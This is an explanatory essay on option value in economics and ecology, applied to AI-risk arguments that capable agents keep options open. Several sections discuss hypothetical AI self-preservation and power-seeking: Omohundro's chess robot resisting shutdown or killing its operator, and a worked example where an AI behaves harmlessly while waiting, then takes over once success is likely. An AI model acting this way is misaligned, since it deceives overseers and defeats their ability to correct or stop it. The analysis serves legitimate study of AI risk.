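# Option value in economics and ecology, and AI agents that keep their options open

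## The claim that capable agents keep their options open

An option is a course of action that an agent can take later but does not have to, and option value is the value of having one. Economists have studied option value since the 1970s, in decisions about whether to develop or preserve natural areas and in business investment, where a firm that has not yet built a factory can still choose to build it. Evolutionary biologists study the related problem of how organisms cope with unpredictable weather from year to year. In all these fields, flexibility has disadvantages, and much of the theory is about when it is worth having despite them.

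Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently capable agent will try to keep its options open whatever its goals are, and will therefore resist shutdown, gather resources and perhaps take power from people. If they are right, an engineer can predict some of an agent's dangerous behavior without knowing what the agent is for. The argument depends heavily on what "keeping options open" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

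### The chess robot and the convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper published in February 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by its own standard, and the robot will act to prevent being turned off.

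In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) supposed that the robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot would then have reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in a pure chess goal counts against murder. It would also have reason to break into computers for more computing power, and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors.

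The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. According to the thesis, certain means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and more resources. He argued that an agent whose goal lies some way in the future has reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can then help bring the goal about. He also thought "drive" was a poor word, since people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons and we don't say they have a drive to do so.

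Neither author made option-keeping central to the argument, as later work did. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open among the convergent goals that people have since proposed, and suggests that most items on the list are forms of power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says explicitly that we can think of an agent's power as the number of options it has. An agent that can reach more outcomes is more likely to be able to reach one it prefers. Carlsmith thought that "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking". Others have since adopted the newer wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, explains power-seeking as AI systems "preferring to keep their options open to achieve whatever goal they're given".

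### From open options to power over people

The argument, in terms of options, has three steps. First, an agent that has been shut down can do almost nothing, so an agent that wants options avoids shutdown. Second, resources let an agent do more, so it has reason to acquire them. Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could use matter, energy and computation for almost any purpose. Third, people control both the off switch and most of the resources. Omohundro expected systems to get what others have by whatever means worked, from trade and manipulation to theft and murder.

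The third step requires much more than the first two. Tarsney sets out the further assumptions needed to get from a general tendency towards power to a catastrophic risk. One is that developers cannot be confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed the tendency. Another is that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity, for instance because it would probably succeed in gaining it.

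In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds a gap earlier in the argument. He splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims, that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals and that agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), applies the same point to self-preservation. Survival may serve one of an agent's goals and damage another, so nobody can infer that the agent will resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and their weights. The inference matters most when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, but it is also hardest to make then, because a catastrophe would wreck many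 of the goals an agent might have.

This is a good objection to the step from usefulness to behaviour, but it doesn't dispute the usefulness itself. Omohundro had already partly conceded the objection. His robot is dangerous because it cares only about chess, and his remedy was to give systems cooperative goals as well. Gallow, another philosopher, goes further. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them.

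### What a traveller should pay for a flexible ticket

Decision theory has a standard way to separate the usefulness of an option from its price. Start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Suppose a traveller values a week on the coast at 10, a week in the mountains at 6 and a week at home at 0. There is one chance in five that a storm will close the coastal railway, and the traveller will know before leaving. A fixed ticket to the coast has an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, of

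0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

A flexible ticket allows a switch to the mountains if the storm comes, and has an expected utility of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

The flexible ticket is therefore worth up to 1.2 more, in units of utility. If it costs 1 more, the traveller should buy it. If a reliable forecast rules out the storm, the fixed ticket yields 10 and the flexible one yields 10 − 1 = 9, so the traveller should buy the fixed ticket.

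One can draw this situation as a decision tree with choice nodes, where the traveller picks a ticket or a train, chance nodes, where the weather determines the branch, and outcomes at the tips. A strategy specifies what to do at every choice node. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which decision theorists call a lottery. In the framework Tarsney uses, an agent's option set is all the lotteries it can still obtain, including those it gets by choosing between strategies at random. With the fixed ticket, the traveller can obtain "home for certain", "coast with probability 0.8, otherwise home", or any mixture of the two. The flexible ticket keeps all of these and adds others, such as "coast with probability 0.8, otherwise mountains". Buying the fixed ticket is an irreversible choice, meaning one that permanently removes options or that the agent can undo only at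 a cost.

If one option set contains another, the best lottery in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller under every utility function. This part of the claim about capable agents is solid. An observer who knows nothing about the traveller's tastes can say that, fare aside, the flexible ticket is at least as good as an inflexible one for anybody. The observer cannot say whether this traveller will buy it, because that depends on the fare, the weather and how much the traveller prefers the coast to the mountains.

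The main proponents acknowledge that gaining more resources is not always worth the effort. Carlsmith remarks that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. The money is equally useful in both cases. Bostrom allows that an agent with no easy way to expand may find it a waste to invest in more resources, and that one arriving late among equally powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. His well-known example of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, but keeps acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, assumes that the agent gives up nothing it values to get those resources. He also gives an example of an animal that deliberately gives up flexibility. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain,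 which it has less use for.

A later essay by Carlsmith, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lays out the trade-off for the extreme case of an AI that considers taking over the world. In simplified form, let *S* be the value the AI places on success, less whatever it dislikes doing on the way, *F* the value of a failed attempt, *B* the value of its best harmless alternative and *p* the probability of success. The attempt is rational only if

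*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*.

With *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and *B* = 0.8, the AI should try only if its chance of success, *p*, is above 80 per cent. When *p* is close to 1, almost any advantage of *S* over *B* is enough, and Carlsmith objects that the classic arguments assume this case without saying so. The time available also matters, because an assistant that must deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that lasts longer.

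### States, rewards and patience

A decision tree of this kind comes to an end, but much of the formal work on AI agents uses the Markov decision process, which can run forever. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each state next, which depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent gains from being in it. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At 0.9, a reward one period away counts for 0.9 times as much as a reward now, and one two periods away for 0.81 times as much.

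In a simple model, the chess robot has two states, "on" and "off", and cannot return from "off". It earns 1 in every period it is on and 0 when it is off. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the roboticist switches it off after the first period, it gets 1. Avoiding shutdown is therefore worth 9, and the robot should resist if the penalty for resisting is, say, 5. For an impatient robot with a discount factor of 0.5, staying on forever is worth 2 and avoiding shutdown is worth only 1, so with the same penalty it should let the roboticist switch it off.

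The reward function matters as much as patience does. If the designer gives "off" a reward of 1.5 per period, then one period on followed by permanent shutdown is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, and the patient robot switches itself off at the first chance. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open, under a precise definition of "most".

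### Four things the phrase can mean

The commonest meaning is waiting to commit. A firm that could build a factory today puts off the decision for a year. Real options theory, a branch of investment economics, studies how much the right to delay is worth and when the firm should stop delaying. (A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make, delay, change or abandon an investment in something other than a financial security.)

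People often confuse keeping options open with the closely related idea of staying able to respond to new information. A government might leave a forest standing until botanists have surveyed it, so that it can still act on what they find. Environmental economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of such learning, provided that nobody takes the irreversible step in the meantime. Delay can also be worthwhile for reasons other than learning, for instance because construction is getting cheaper.

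Evolutionary biologists use the term bet-hedging for the ways organisms spread risk over different outcomes. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that germinate in different years, so one drought cannot kill all the offspring. The risk is spread in advance, with no decision left for later, so bet-hedging only resembles flexibility. It lowers the average yield but also reduces variation between generations.

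The last meaning is moving to where more outcomes are reachable. It covers the theorems about power-seeking and an older proposal about organisms and robots. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) started from mobility, the number of distinct moves a player has, which is a good guide to strong positions in the board game Othello. They generalised this to empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent could send from its actuators through the world to its own sensors within a given number of steps. If chance plays no part and the agent sees everything, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states make three bits. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that an agent maximise empowerment when it has no specific task. In Bostrom's thesis, by contrast, an agent seeks options because they serve a goal it already has.

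These meanings can conflict. Omohundro expected systems to acquire resources early, so that they could use them for longer and forestall competitors. This keeps more outcomes reachable, but it may require early, irreversible commitments that an investor who values waiting would avoid. The chess robot is also an awkward case, because it is certain of its goal, expects no new information and spreads no risk. Its reason to resist shutdown is the value of playing chess, and keeping other options open would add nothing to that reason.

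### A project that costs 80

We can compare the theories using one small numerical example. A firm can build a project for 80, which it cannot recover once spent. The project pays either 120 or 60 with equal probability. Delaying by one period reduces the project's value by a tenth, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. The firm cares only about expected money, so we can treat money as utility. The example doesn't specify whether the firm learns the payoff while it waits or only after it builds.

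If the firm commits now, it gains 40 in the good case and loses 20 in the bad one. The expected value is

0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 60 − 80 = 10.

Never building is worth 0, so a firm that had to choose between now and never would build.

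## Waiting before an irreversible investment: real options

Suppose the firm can wait one period and will learn the payoff while it waits. If the payoff turns out to be 120, the firm builds and gains 40. If it turns out to be 60, the firm doesn't build and loses nothing. Delay costs a tenth of the value, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18,

compared with 10 for building now. The firm should wait, even though the project already looks profitable. The difference of 8 is the Dixit-Pindyck option value: the gain from being able to choose now or later, with learning, over having to choose now or never. The name comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote the classic textbook on the subject, *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994).

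Business schools usually teach the net present value rule, which is to invest if the present value of a project's expected income at least covers its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule leaves out the value of the option to wait, which a firm gives up when it invests. If building costs 80 and the option is worth 18, the full cost of building now is 80 + 18 = 98, which is more than the expected payoff of 90.

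Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the first year's revenue would be worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake.

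### From corporate debt to the Everglades

The idea of a real option comes from Myers (1976), *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, which sought to explain why firms don't borrow as much as they can, even though they can deduct interest from their taxes. Myers divided a firm's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later, and observed that the opportunities resemble call options. A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, and the holder uses it only if the share is worth more than that. Similarly, a firm with an opportunity to build a factory has the right to pay the construction cost and receive the factory. The journal version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), introduced the term "real options".

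Myers also showed that debt can lead a firm to leave worthwhile options unused. If the firm owes its creditors a sum *P*, its shareholders gain from a new project only when the project is worth more than its cost plus *P*, so the firm will pass up some projects that are worth more than they cost.

Myers's firm could invest on only one date. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) asked when a firm should invest if it can wait as long as it likes. Their first example was a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the ecology once the canal is built, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) reported that the benefits may have to be twice the costs under reasonable assumptions about growth, interest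 and volatility.

### The bad news principle

If we spread the project's payoffs out to 140 and 40, their average is still 90 and building now is still worth 10, but the value of waiting rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 27. A firm that waits benefits from the increase in the good payoff and avoids the fall in the bad one by not building. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the option more valuable and the firm less willing to use it. Pindyck thought this helped explain the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

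For a good payoff *U* above 80 and a bad payoff *D* below 80, building now is worth 0.5*U* + 0.5*D* − 80 and waiting is worth 0.45*U* − 36. Building now is therefore better by

0.05*U* + 0.5*D* − 44.

With payoffs of 120 and 60, this comes to −8, as before. A change in the bad payoff changes this figure ten times as much as an equal change in the good one. The firm would build now if the bad payoff rose from 60 to just over 76, or if the good payoff rose from 120 to more than 280.

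A firm that waits will still build if the news is good, and loses only a tenth of the gain by delaying. If the news is bad, it avoids the whole loss. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into a rule that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the project example, the cost of delay is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 and the expected mistake is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the firm should wait. Bernanke assumed that delay adds a fixed amount to the building cost, and under that assumption the size of the good payoff doesn't affect the comparison.

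Economists call this the bad news principle, after Bernanke's 1983 version of the argument. According to *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, the point at which a firm should invest may stay the same when the only profits that change are sufficiently high ones.

A project can improve on average and still give the firm more reason to wait. Payoffs of 140 and 50 average 95, up from the original 90. Building now is then worth 15 and waiting is worth 27, so the advantage of waiting grows from 8 to 12.

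Bernanke also pointed out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon. If the firm learned nothing while it waited, delay would only reduce its gain from 10 to 9.

### How far above its cost a project's value must rise

Firms rarely get all their information at once. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the value *V* of the finished project moves up and down at random all the time, according to a process called geometric Brownian motion:

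d*V* = *αV* d*t* + *σV* d*z*.

Here *α* is the average growth rate of the value, *σ* is its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), and d*z* is a small random shock. The firm knows the project's current value but not its future value. It can get the project at any time, with no deadline, by paying a fixed cost *I*.

The firm's problem is to pick a threshold *C* and invest when *V* first reaches it. A higher threshold gives a larger gain, *C* − *I*, but *V* takes longer to get there. McDonald and Siegel showed that a payment of 1 on the day *V* reaches *C* is worth (*V*/*C*)^*β* today, where *β* depends on the interest rate, the volatility and the cost of waiting. So the firm should choose *C* to maximise

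(*C* − *I*) × (*V*/*C*)^*β*,

and the best choice is

*C* = *β*/(*β* − 1) × *I*.

In Pindyck's version of the model,

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}.

The interest rate on safe assets is *r*. The payout rate, *δ*, is the return that investors require from a project with this much risk, minus the rate at which the project's value grows. It measures the cost of waiting. Pindyck compared it to the rent from an apartment building, which goes to the owner and not to someone who only holds an option to buy. If the project's value, *V*, rises by 1 per cent, the option's value rises by about *β* per cent. *β* is greater than 1 whenever waiting has a cost.

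With *r* and *δ* both at 4 per cent and volatility at 20 per cent, *β* is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. We can check this for a project that costs 1 and is worth 1 today. A threshold of 2 gives an option value of 1 × (1/2)² = 0.25. Thresholds of 1.5 and 3 both give about 0.22, the first because the gain is too small and the second because it comes too late. Other values of the parameters give very different thresholds:

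| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | *β* | Threshold as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 4% | 1% | 20% | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The cost of waiting has as much effect as volatility. If the payout rate is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting and never invests, however valuable the project becomes. If the payout rate is very high, the multiple is close to 1 and the ordinary net present value rule is nearly correct.

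The effect of the interest rate depends on what else changes. In the last row the payout rate stays fixed, and a higher interest rate encourages waiting because it reduces a future cost in today's money. McDonald and Siegel instead fixed the project's growth rate, so a higher interest rate also raises the cost of waiting. On that assumption, raising the interest rate from 4 to 8 per cent lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.6. They found that a risk of the opportunity vanishing has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so a 4 per cent chance each year that a rival will take it would also lower the multiple to about 1.6.

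McDonald and Siegel noted that if *α* is less than half of *σ*², the project's value may never reach the threshold, so the firm may never invest. When the value has no average growth, as in their simplest case, a firm that starts with *V* equal to the cost and waits for *V* to double has a 50% chance of ever investing.

### Abandoning, expanding and switching

A firm may also have options after it has started a project. *Valuing Oil Properties* (Smith and McCardle, 1998) gives several examples. An oil company can abandon exploration if the first results are disappointing, or drill more wells to speed up production. A manufacturer with factories in several countries can switch production between them as exchange rates change.

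The option to abandon a project makes starting it less risky. Suppose the firm in the project example could build now and sell the project for 76 in today's money if it learns that the project pays only 60. The firm would then be indifferent between building now and waiting. At any higher resale price, it should build now.

An irreversible investment can also create options, such as the option to expand, and this can favour starting early. If only a firm that builds now can add a second, identical plant next period, the right to do so is worth 18, and building now is worth 10 + 18 = 28.

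McDonald and Siegel also applied their analysis to scrapping. An owner who scraps a project gives up any chance that its value will recover, so keeping it running can be the better choice even when it is already worth less than its scrap value. With interest and payout rates of 4 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, the owner should continue until the project is worth half its scrap value.

A mine is a more complicated case, because its owner can close it temporarily. *When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) used Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz's 1985 model, in which a mine is open, closed or abandoned. Closing and reopening both cost money, so the owner closes the mine when the metal's price falls below one level and reopens it only when the price rises above a higher level. Between the two levels the owner leaves the mine as it is, so whether it is open depends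 on its past as well as on today's price, an effect called hysteresis. Higher volatility pushes the two levels further apart, so mines tend to stay as they are, whether open or closed.

### Tests on mines, wells and people

Moel and Tufano tested this model on 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. They counted 86 closures that the owners blamed on the low price of gold, and 10 reopenings for economic reasons. Largely as the model predicts, whether a mine was open depended on the level and volatility of the gold price, on interest rates, and on the mine's own costs and reserves. They also found strong evidence of hysteresis. But whether a mine was open also depended on how profitable the firm's other mines and businesses were, which should not matter in a strict real options model. Because so few mines reopened, the study is much more informative about closing mines than about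 reopening them.

Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, measured whether firms respond to uncertainty by the right amount. He studied 1,150 infill wells, drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003 to tap small pockets of oil that older wells in a field had missed. He chose fields with a single operator, so that no neighbour could drain the oil while a company waited. He used the prices of options on oil futures to estimate how volatile companies expected the oil price to be.

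Kellogg estimated a coefficient that would be 0 if companies ignored changes in volatility and 1 if they responded optimally under the theory. The estimate was 1.039, with a standard error of 0.064. Most of the companies were small, and he doubted they were solving the equations, but he thought rules of thumb might have brought them close to the right answer. They had a financial incentive to time their drilling well. In one example with high volatility, a company that drilled immediately would expect a profit of about $97,000, while the right to drill at the best time was worth $148,000, or 52 per cent more.

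The result is less secure than you would expect from its small standard error. Drilling fell in mid-1998 and stayed low while volatility was high. When Kellogg allowed for some other cause of that fall, his best estimate hardly changed, but he could no longer rule out a coefficient of 0.416. The coefficient dropped to 0.288, which he could not distinguish from zero, when he measured expected volatility from past prices instead of traded options. He suggested that some earlier studies had found little response because they relied on past prices.

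Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mining and lowered the copper price at which many mines were worth opening. This contradicts the simple prediction that uncertainty delays investment, but the theory allows exceptions. McDonald and Siegel showed that higher volatility can reduce the value of waiting if investors dislike risk and the project tends to do well when the stock market does.

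More recently, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2019), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied 2,853 shale gas drilling units in Oklahoma, where firms can see what their neighbours are doing. When drilling on the adjacent units rose by one standard deviation, a firm became between 10.9 and 38.2 per cent more likely to drill. To separate this influence from shared geology, they used differences in how highly the neighbours ranked their own projects. The effect was largest when the neighbours had the most experience, which suggests that firms were learning from them. The standard model's predictions differed from when firms drilled, but they came closer once Décaire and colleagues included what firms could learn from neighbouring wells.

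In a 2010 laboratory experiment cited by Kellogg, John List and Michael Haigh found that both students and professional traders generally adjusted the timing of their investments to the uncertainty of the payoffs. The evidence supports the direction of the theory's predictions better than its exact thresholds, and most of it comes from mining and drilling. Elder (2024), in a presentation on oil drilling, still described the evidence on individual firms as limited.

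### Options that nobody can trade

Oil and gold are convenient to study because they have market prices. The original theory of financial options also depends on such prices, and Pindyck showed how its method applies to the widget factory. An investor holds the option to build and sells 8.5 widgets short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If the price of widgets rises to $150, the option is worth $850 and the debt is $1,275. If the price falls to $50, the option is worth nothing and the debt is $425. The investor's net position is a debt of $425 either way, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the safe rate of interest. This gives an option value of $386, the same as before, and the result doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

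This method requires a traded asset, or a combination of them, whose price moves exactly with the project's value. Smith and McCardle considered this unrealistic for most real projects. An oil company can protect itself against a fall in the oil price by trading futures, but no security pays out when a particular reservoir produces less than expected. If suitable assets exist, everyone who can trade them should agree on what the option is worth, whatever their beliefs and preferences. Otherwise the option's value depends on who holds it. Pindyck noted that one can then still calculate a threshold, but that no theory provides the correct discount rate without further assumptions about preferences.

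Henderson (2004), in *Valuing Real Options without a Perfect Spanning Asset*, analysed a risk-averse firm that can hedge only part of its risk. The option to invest is worth less to such a firm, and the firm should invest earlier than the standard model recommends. It should still wait somewhat, even if it can't hedge any of the risk. In some cases where the standard model recommends waiting forever, Henderson found a finite threshold at which the firm should invest.

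An AI agent's options usually can't be valued from market prices, because no traded asset has a price that tracks how much the agent would gain from another month of operation or from access to more computers. As with the traveller's flexible ticket, an observer needs to know the agent's goals, beliefs and patience to work out what these options are worth to it.

### What the theory predicts for an artificial agent

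In the firm's position, an agent that maximises expected reward would wait because it expects to learn something useful, can't undo the investment, and loses little by delaying. If it expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 9, so it would build now. If it could recover the full 80 in the bad case, building now would be worth 0.5 × 40 = 20, so it would also build now. With a discount factor below 0.5 instead of 0.9, it would build now because waiting would be worth less than the 10 it gets from building now.

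An agent that waits learns the payoff after one period, then either builds or drops the project. In the continuous model, it invests as soon as the project's value reaches the threshold. Under this theory, an agent will keep its options open forever only if waiting is free or conditions never become good enough to invest.

A very patient agent, though, could wait a long time before investing. If the interest and payout rates were both 0.1 per cent, with volatility at 20 per cent, the agent should wait until the project was worth about 22 times its cost. It might then behave much like an agent with a general preference for keeping its options open.

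Some waiting by AI agents would be welcome. Suppose a software agent has instructions to delete a database if it is obsolete, and thinks that it is. Deletion is irreversible, and the agent can check with the owner in a minute, so it should ask first and delete the database if the owner agrees. Under real options theory, keeping the database forever just in case would be a mistake.

But an agent that waits isn't necessarily safe. Carlsmith's AI, which is thinking about taking over the world, values success at 1, failure at 0 and the best harmless alternative at 0.8. If its chance of success is 90 per cent, an attempt now is worth 0.9. Suppose that it could wait and find out whether an attempt would succeed, but that the delay would reduce all these values by 5 per cent. Waiting would then be worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.931. The AI therefore does best to wait, behave harmlessly in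 the meantime, and then try to take over if it learns that it would succeed.

The scrapping rule comes closest to the claim that agents will resist shutdown. An agent that is unsure whether its work is still worth doing, and that regards shutdown as permanent, may have reason to keep going even when stopping looks somewhat better on average. This reason is weaker if operators can easily restart the agent, and it disappears if the agent expects to learn nothing that would change its mind.

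## Learning before an irreversible step: quasi-option value

Environmental economists were working on a similar problem before the term "real options" existed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied decisions about irreplaceable natural assets. In the standard case, a government can develop a wild area now or wait. Development destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting may let the government learn what the wilderness is worth. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and recommended development if the total was positive. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method leaves out part of the case for preservation, which they called quasi-option value.

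The project example applies here if the project is a dam. The dam costs 80, and its payoff is the value of the electricity minus the value of the forest it floods, which is 120 if the forest is ordinary and 60 if it contains something precious, such as a plant with medical uses. A botanical survey will determine which is true within one period. Building now is worth 10 and waiting for the survey is worth 18, as before.

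The "quasi" is there because economists already used "option value" for something else. Burton Weisbrod introduced that older idea in 1964, and later research traced it to risk aversion (Graham-Tomasi, 1993, *Quasi-Option Value*). Suppose a national park will be worth 100 to a woman in half of her possible futures and nothing in the rest, so it is worth 50 to her on average. If she would want the park mainly when she is poor, it works like insurance, and she might pay more than 50 today to keep it open. She might pay less than 50 if she would want it mainly when she is rich. Weisbrod's option value is what she would pay minus 50, so it can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it exists even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk.

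### Three values of holding back

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separated the benefits of waiting by valuing the same act, holding back in the first period, under three different assumptions about what comes next:

- *L* is its value if the decision maker will learn the payoff and can then choose whether to build.
- *P* is its value if the decision maker can still build later but will learn nothing in the meantime.
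- *N* is its value if the choice is now or never, so that holding back means never building.

In the project example *L* is 18. *P* is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because a firm that learns nothing would simply build one period late. *N* is 0. Quasi-option value is the part of the benefit that comes from learning:

*L* − *P* = 18 − 9 = 9.

Traeger called the rest simple option value. It is the value of being able to build later, without any new information:

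*P* − *N* = 9 − 0 = 9.

The net present value of building now, 10, is also measured against never building. So the firm should build now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Because 10 is less than 9 + 9, the firm should wait. Each component alone is less than 10, so a firm that counted only one would build too early.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value instead compares the best choice available with learning and the right to delay, worth 18 in this example, with the best now-or-never choice, worth 10. The difference is 8. The table shows how the three measures change for different versions of the project. *N* is 0 in every case.

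| Project | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Net present value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 | Wait |
| Discount factor 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | Build now |
| Cost 90 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | Wait |
| Cost 100 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 9 | Wait |
| Payoffs 120 and 90 | 0 | 22.5 | 25 | 0 | Build now |

At a discount factor of 0.4, a firm that waits still benefits from learning, but not enough to justify waiting. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that one should wait. Traeger considered the Dixit-Pindyck value the more straightforward decision rule because a positive value does prove this. The other two measures are more useful for identifying where the value of waiting comes from.

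### Whether the two option values are the same

Economists took some time to agree that these quantities differ. Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, argued that they were formally equivalent (Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). He subtracted the best value a decision maker can get without learning from the best it can get with learning. Each is the larger of the value of building now and the value of waiting. Fisher then dropped the value of building now from both, which is valid only if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning. In the project example, building now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 18 with learning but only 9 without it. The true difference is therefore 18 − 10 = 8, while Fisher's formula gives 18 − 9 = 9.

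Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into two parts. The first is quasi-option value, and the second is what the decision maker gains or loses by postponing the project without learning anything. In the project example, the parts are 9 and 9 − 10 = −1, which add up to 8. Traeger extended this to cases that Mensink and Requate had set aside, such as projects that lose money on average. In those cases, the Dixit-Pindyck value and quasi-option value are often equal, as they are in the table when the dam costs 90 or 100.

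The confusion between the two concepts has continued despite the proof. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, treats them as distinct near the beginning but as the same in its conclusion.

### News that would change the choice

If the dam pays either 120 or 90, the survey would still remove the planner's uncertainty, but the planner would build the dam whatever the result, so quasi-option value is zero. Graham-Tomasi proved more generally that, when natural resources are used over many periods, the prospect of better information makes a planner more cautious only if some of the possible news would restrain later use and some would not.

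The same holds for information that is merely unreliable. Suppose that the survey in the original example gives the right answer with probability *a*. After a favourable report, building is worth

120*a* + 60(1 − *a*) − 80 = 60*a* − 20,

and after an unfavourable one it is worth 40 − 60*a*. If the survey is right 60 per cent of the time, an unfavourable report still leaves the dam worth 4. The planner would build either way, and the survey is worthless. It begins to have some value when *a* passes two-thirds, because an unfavourable report would then stop the dam. Waiting for it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (60*a* − 20), which exceeds 10 only when *a* is above about 70 per cent. So an imperfect survey can be informative and still not worth having, or worth having but not worth waiting for.

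Real estimates of quasi-option value are rare. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, made a partly hypothetical one for a mountain habitat in Mexico, home to a wild perennial relative of corn that breeders might use to create a cheaper crop. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit. Although future development was worth more on average than future preservation ($3.11 billion against $0.76 billion), quasi-option value was $0.33 billion. A planner should therefore develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion. The estimate depends on the probabilities they chose, and they admitted to "cheating", since botanists had already found the plant.

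The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people wanted a discount for committing at once instead of having another year to learn, and this discount was more than 75 per cent of the total they would pay. These cases are too few to support a general claim about the size of quasi-option value.

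### When only the irreversible step brings information

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. The economist A. Myrick Freeman objected in 1984 that this is not always true, and he also disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that his objection about the sign confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.4, for example, waiting is worth 8 and building now is worth 10, so the net benefit of waiting is −2. Quasi-option value is still 4, because a planner who waited would gain that much from learning.

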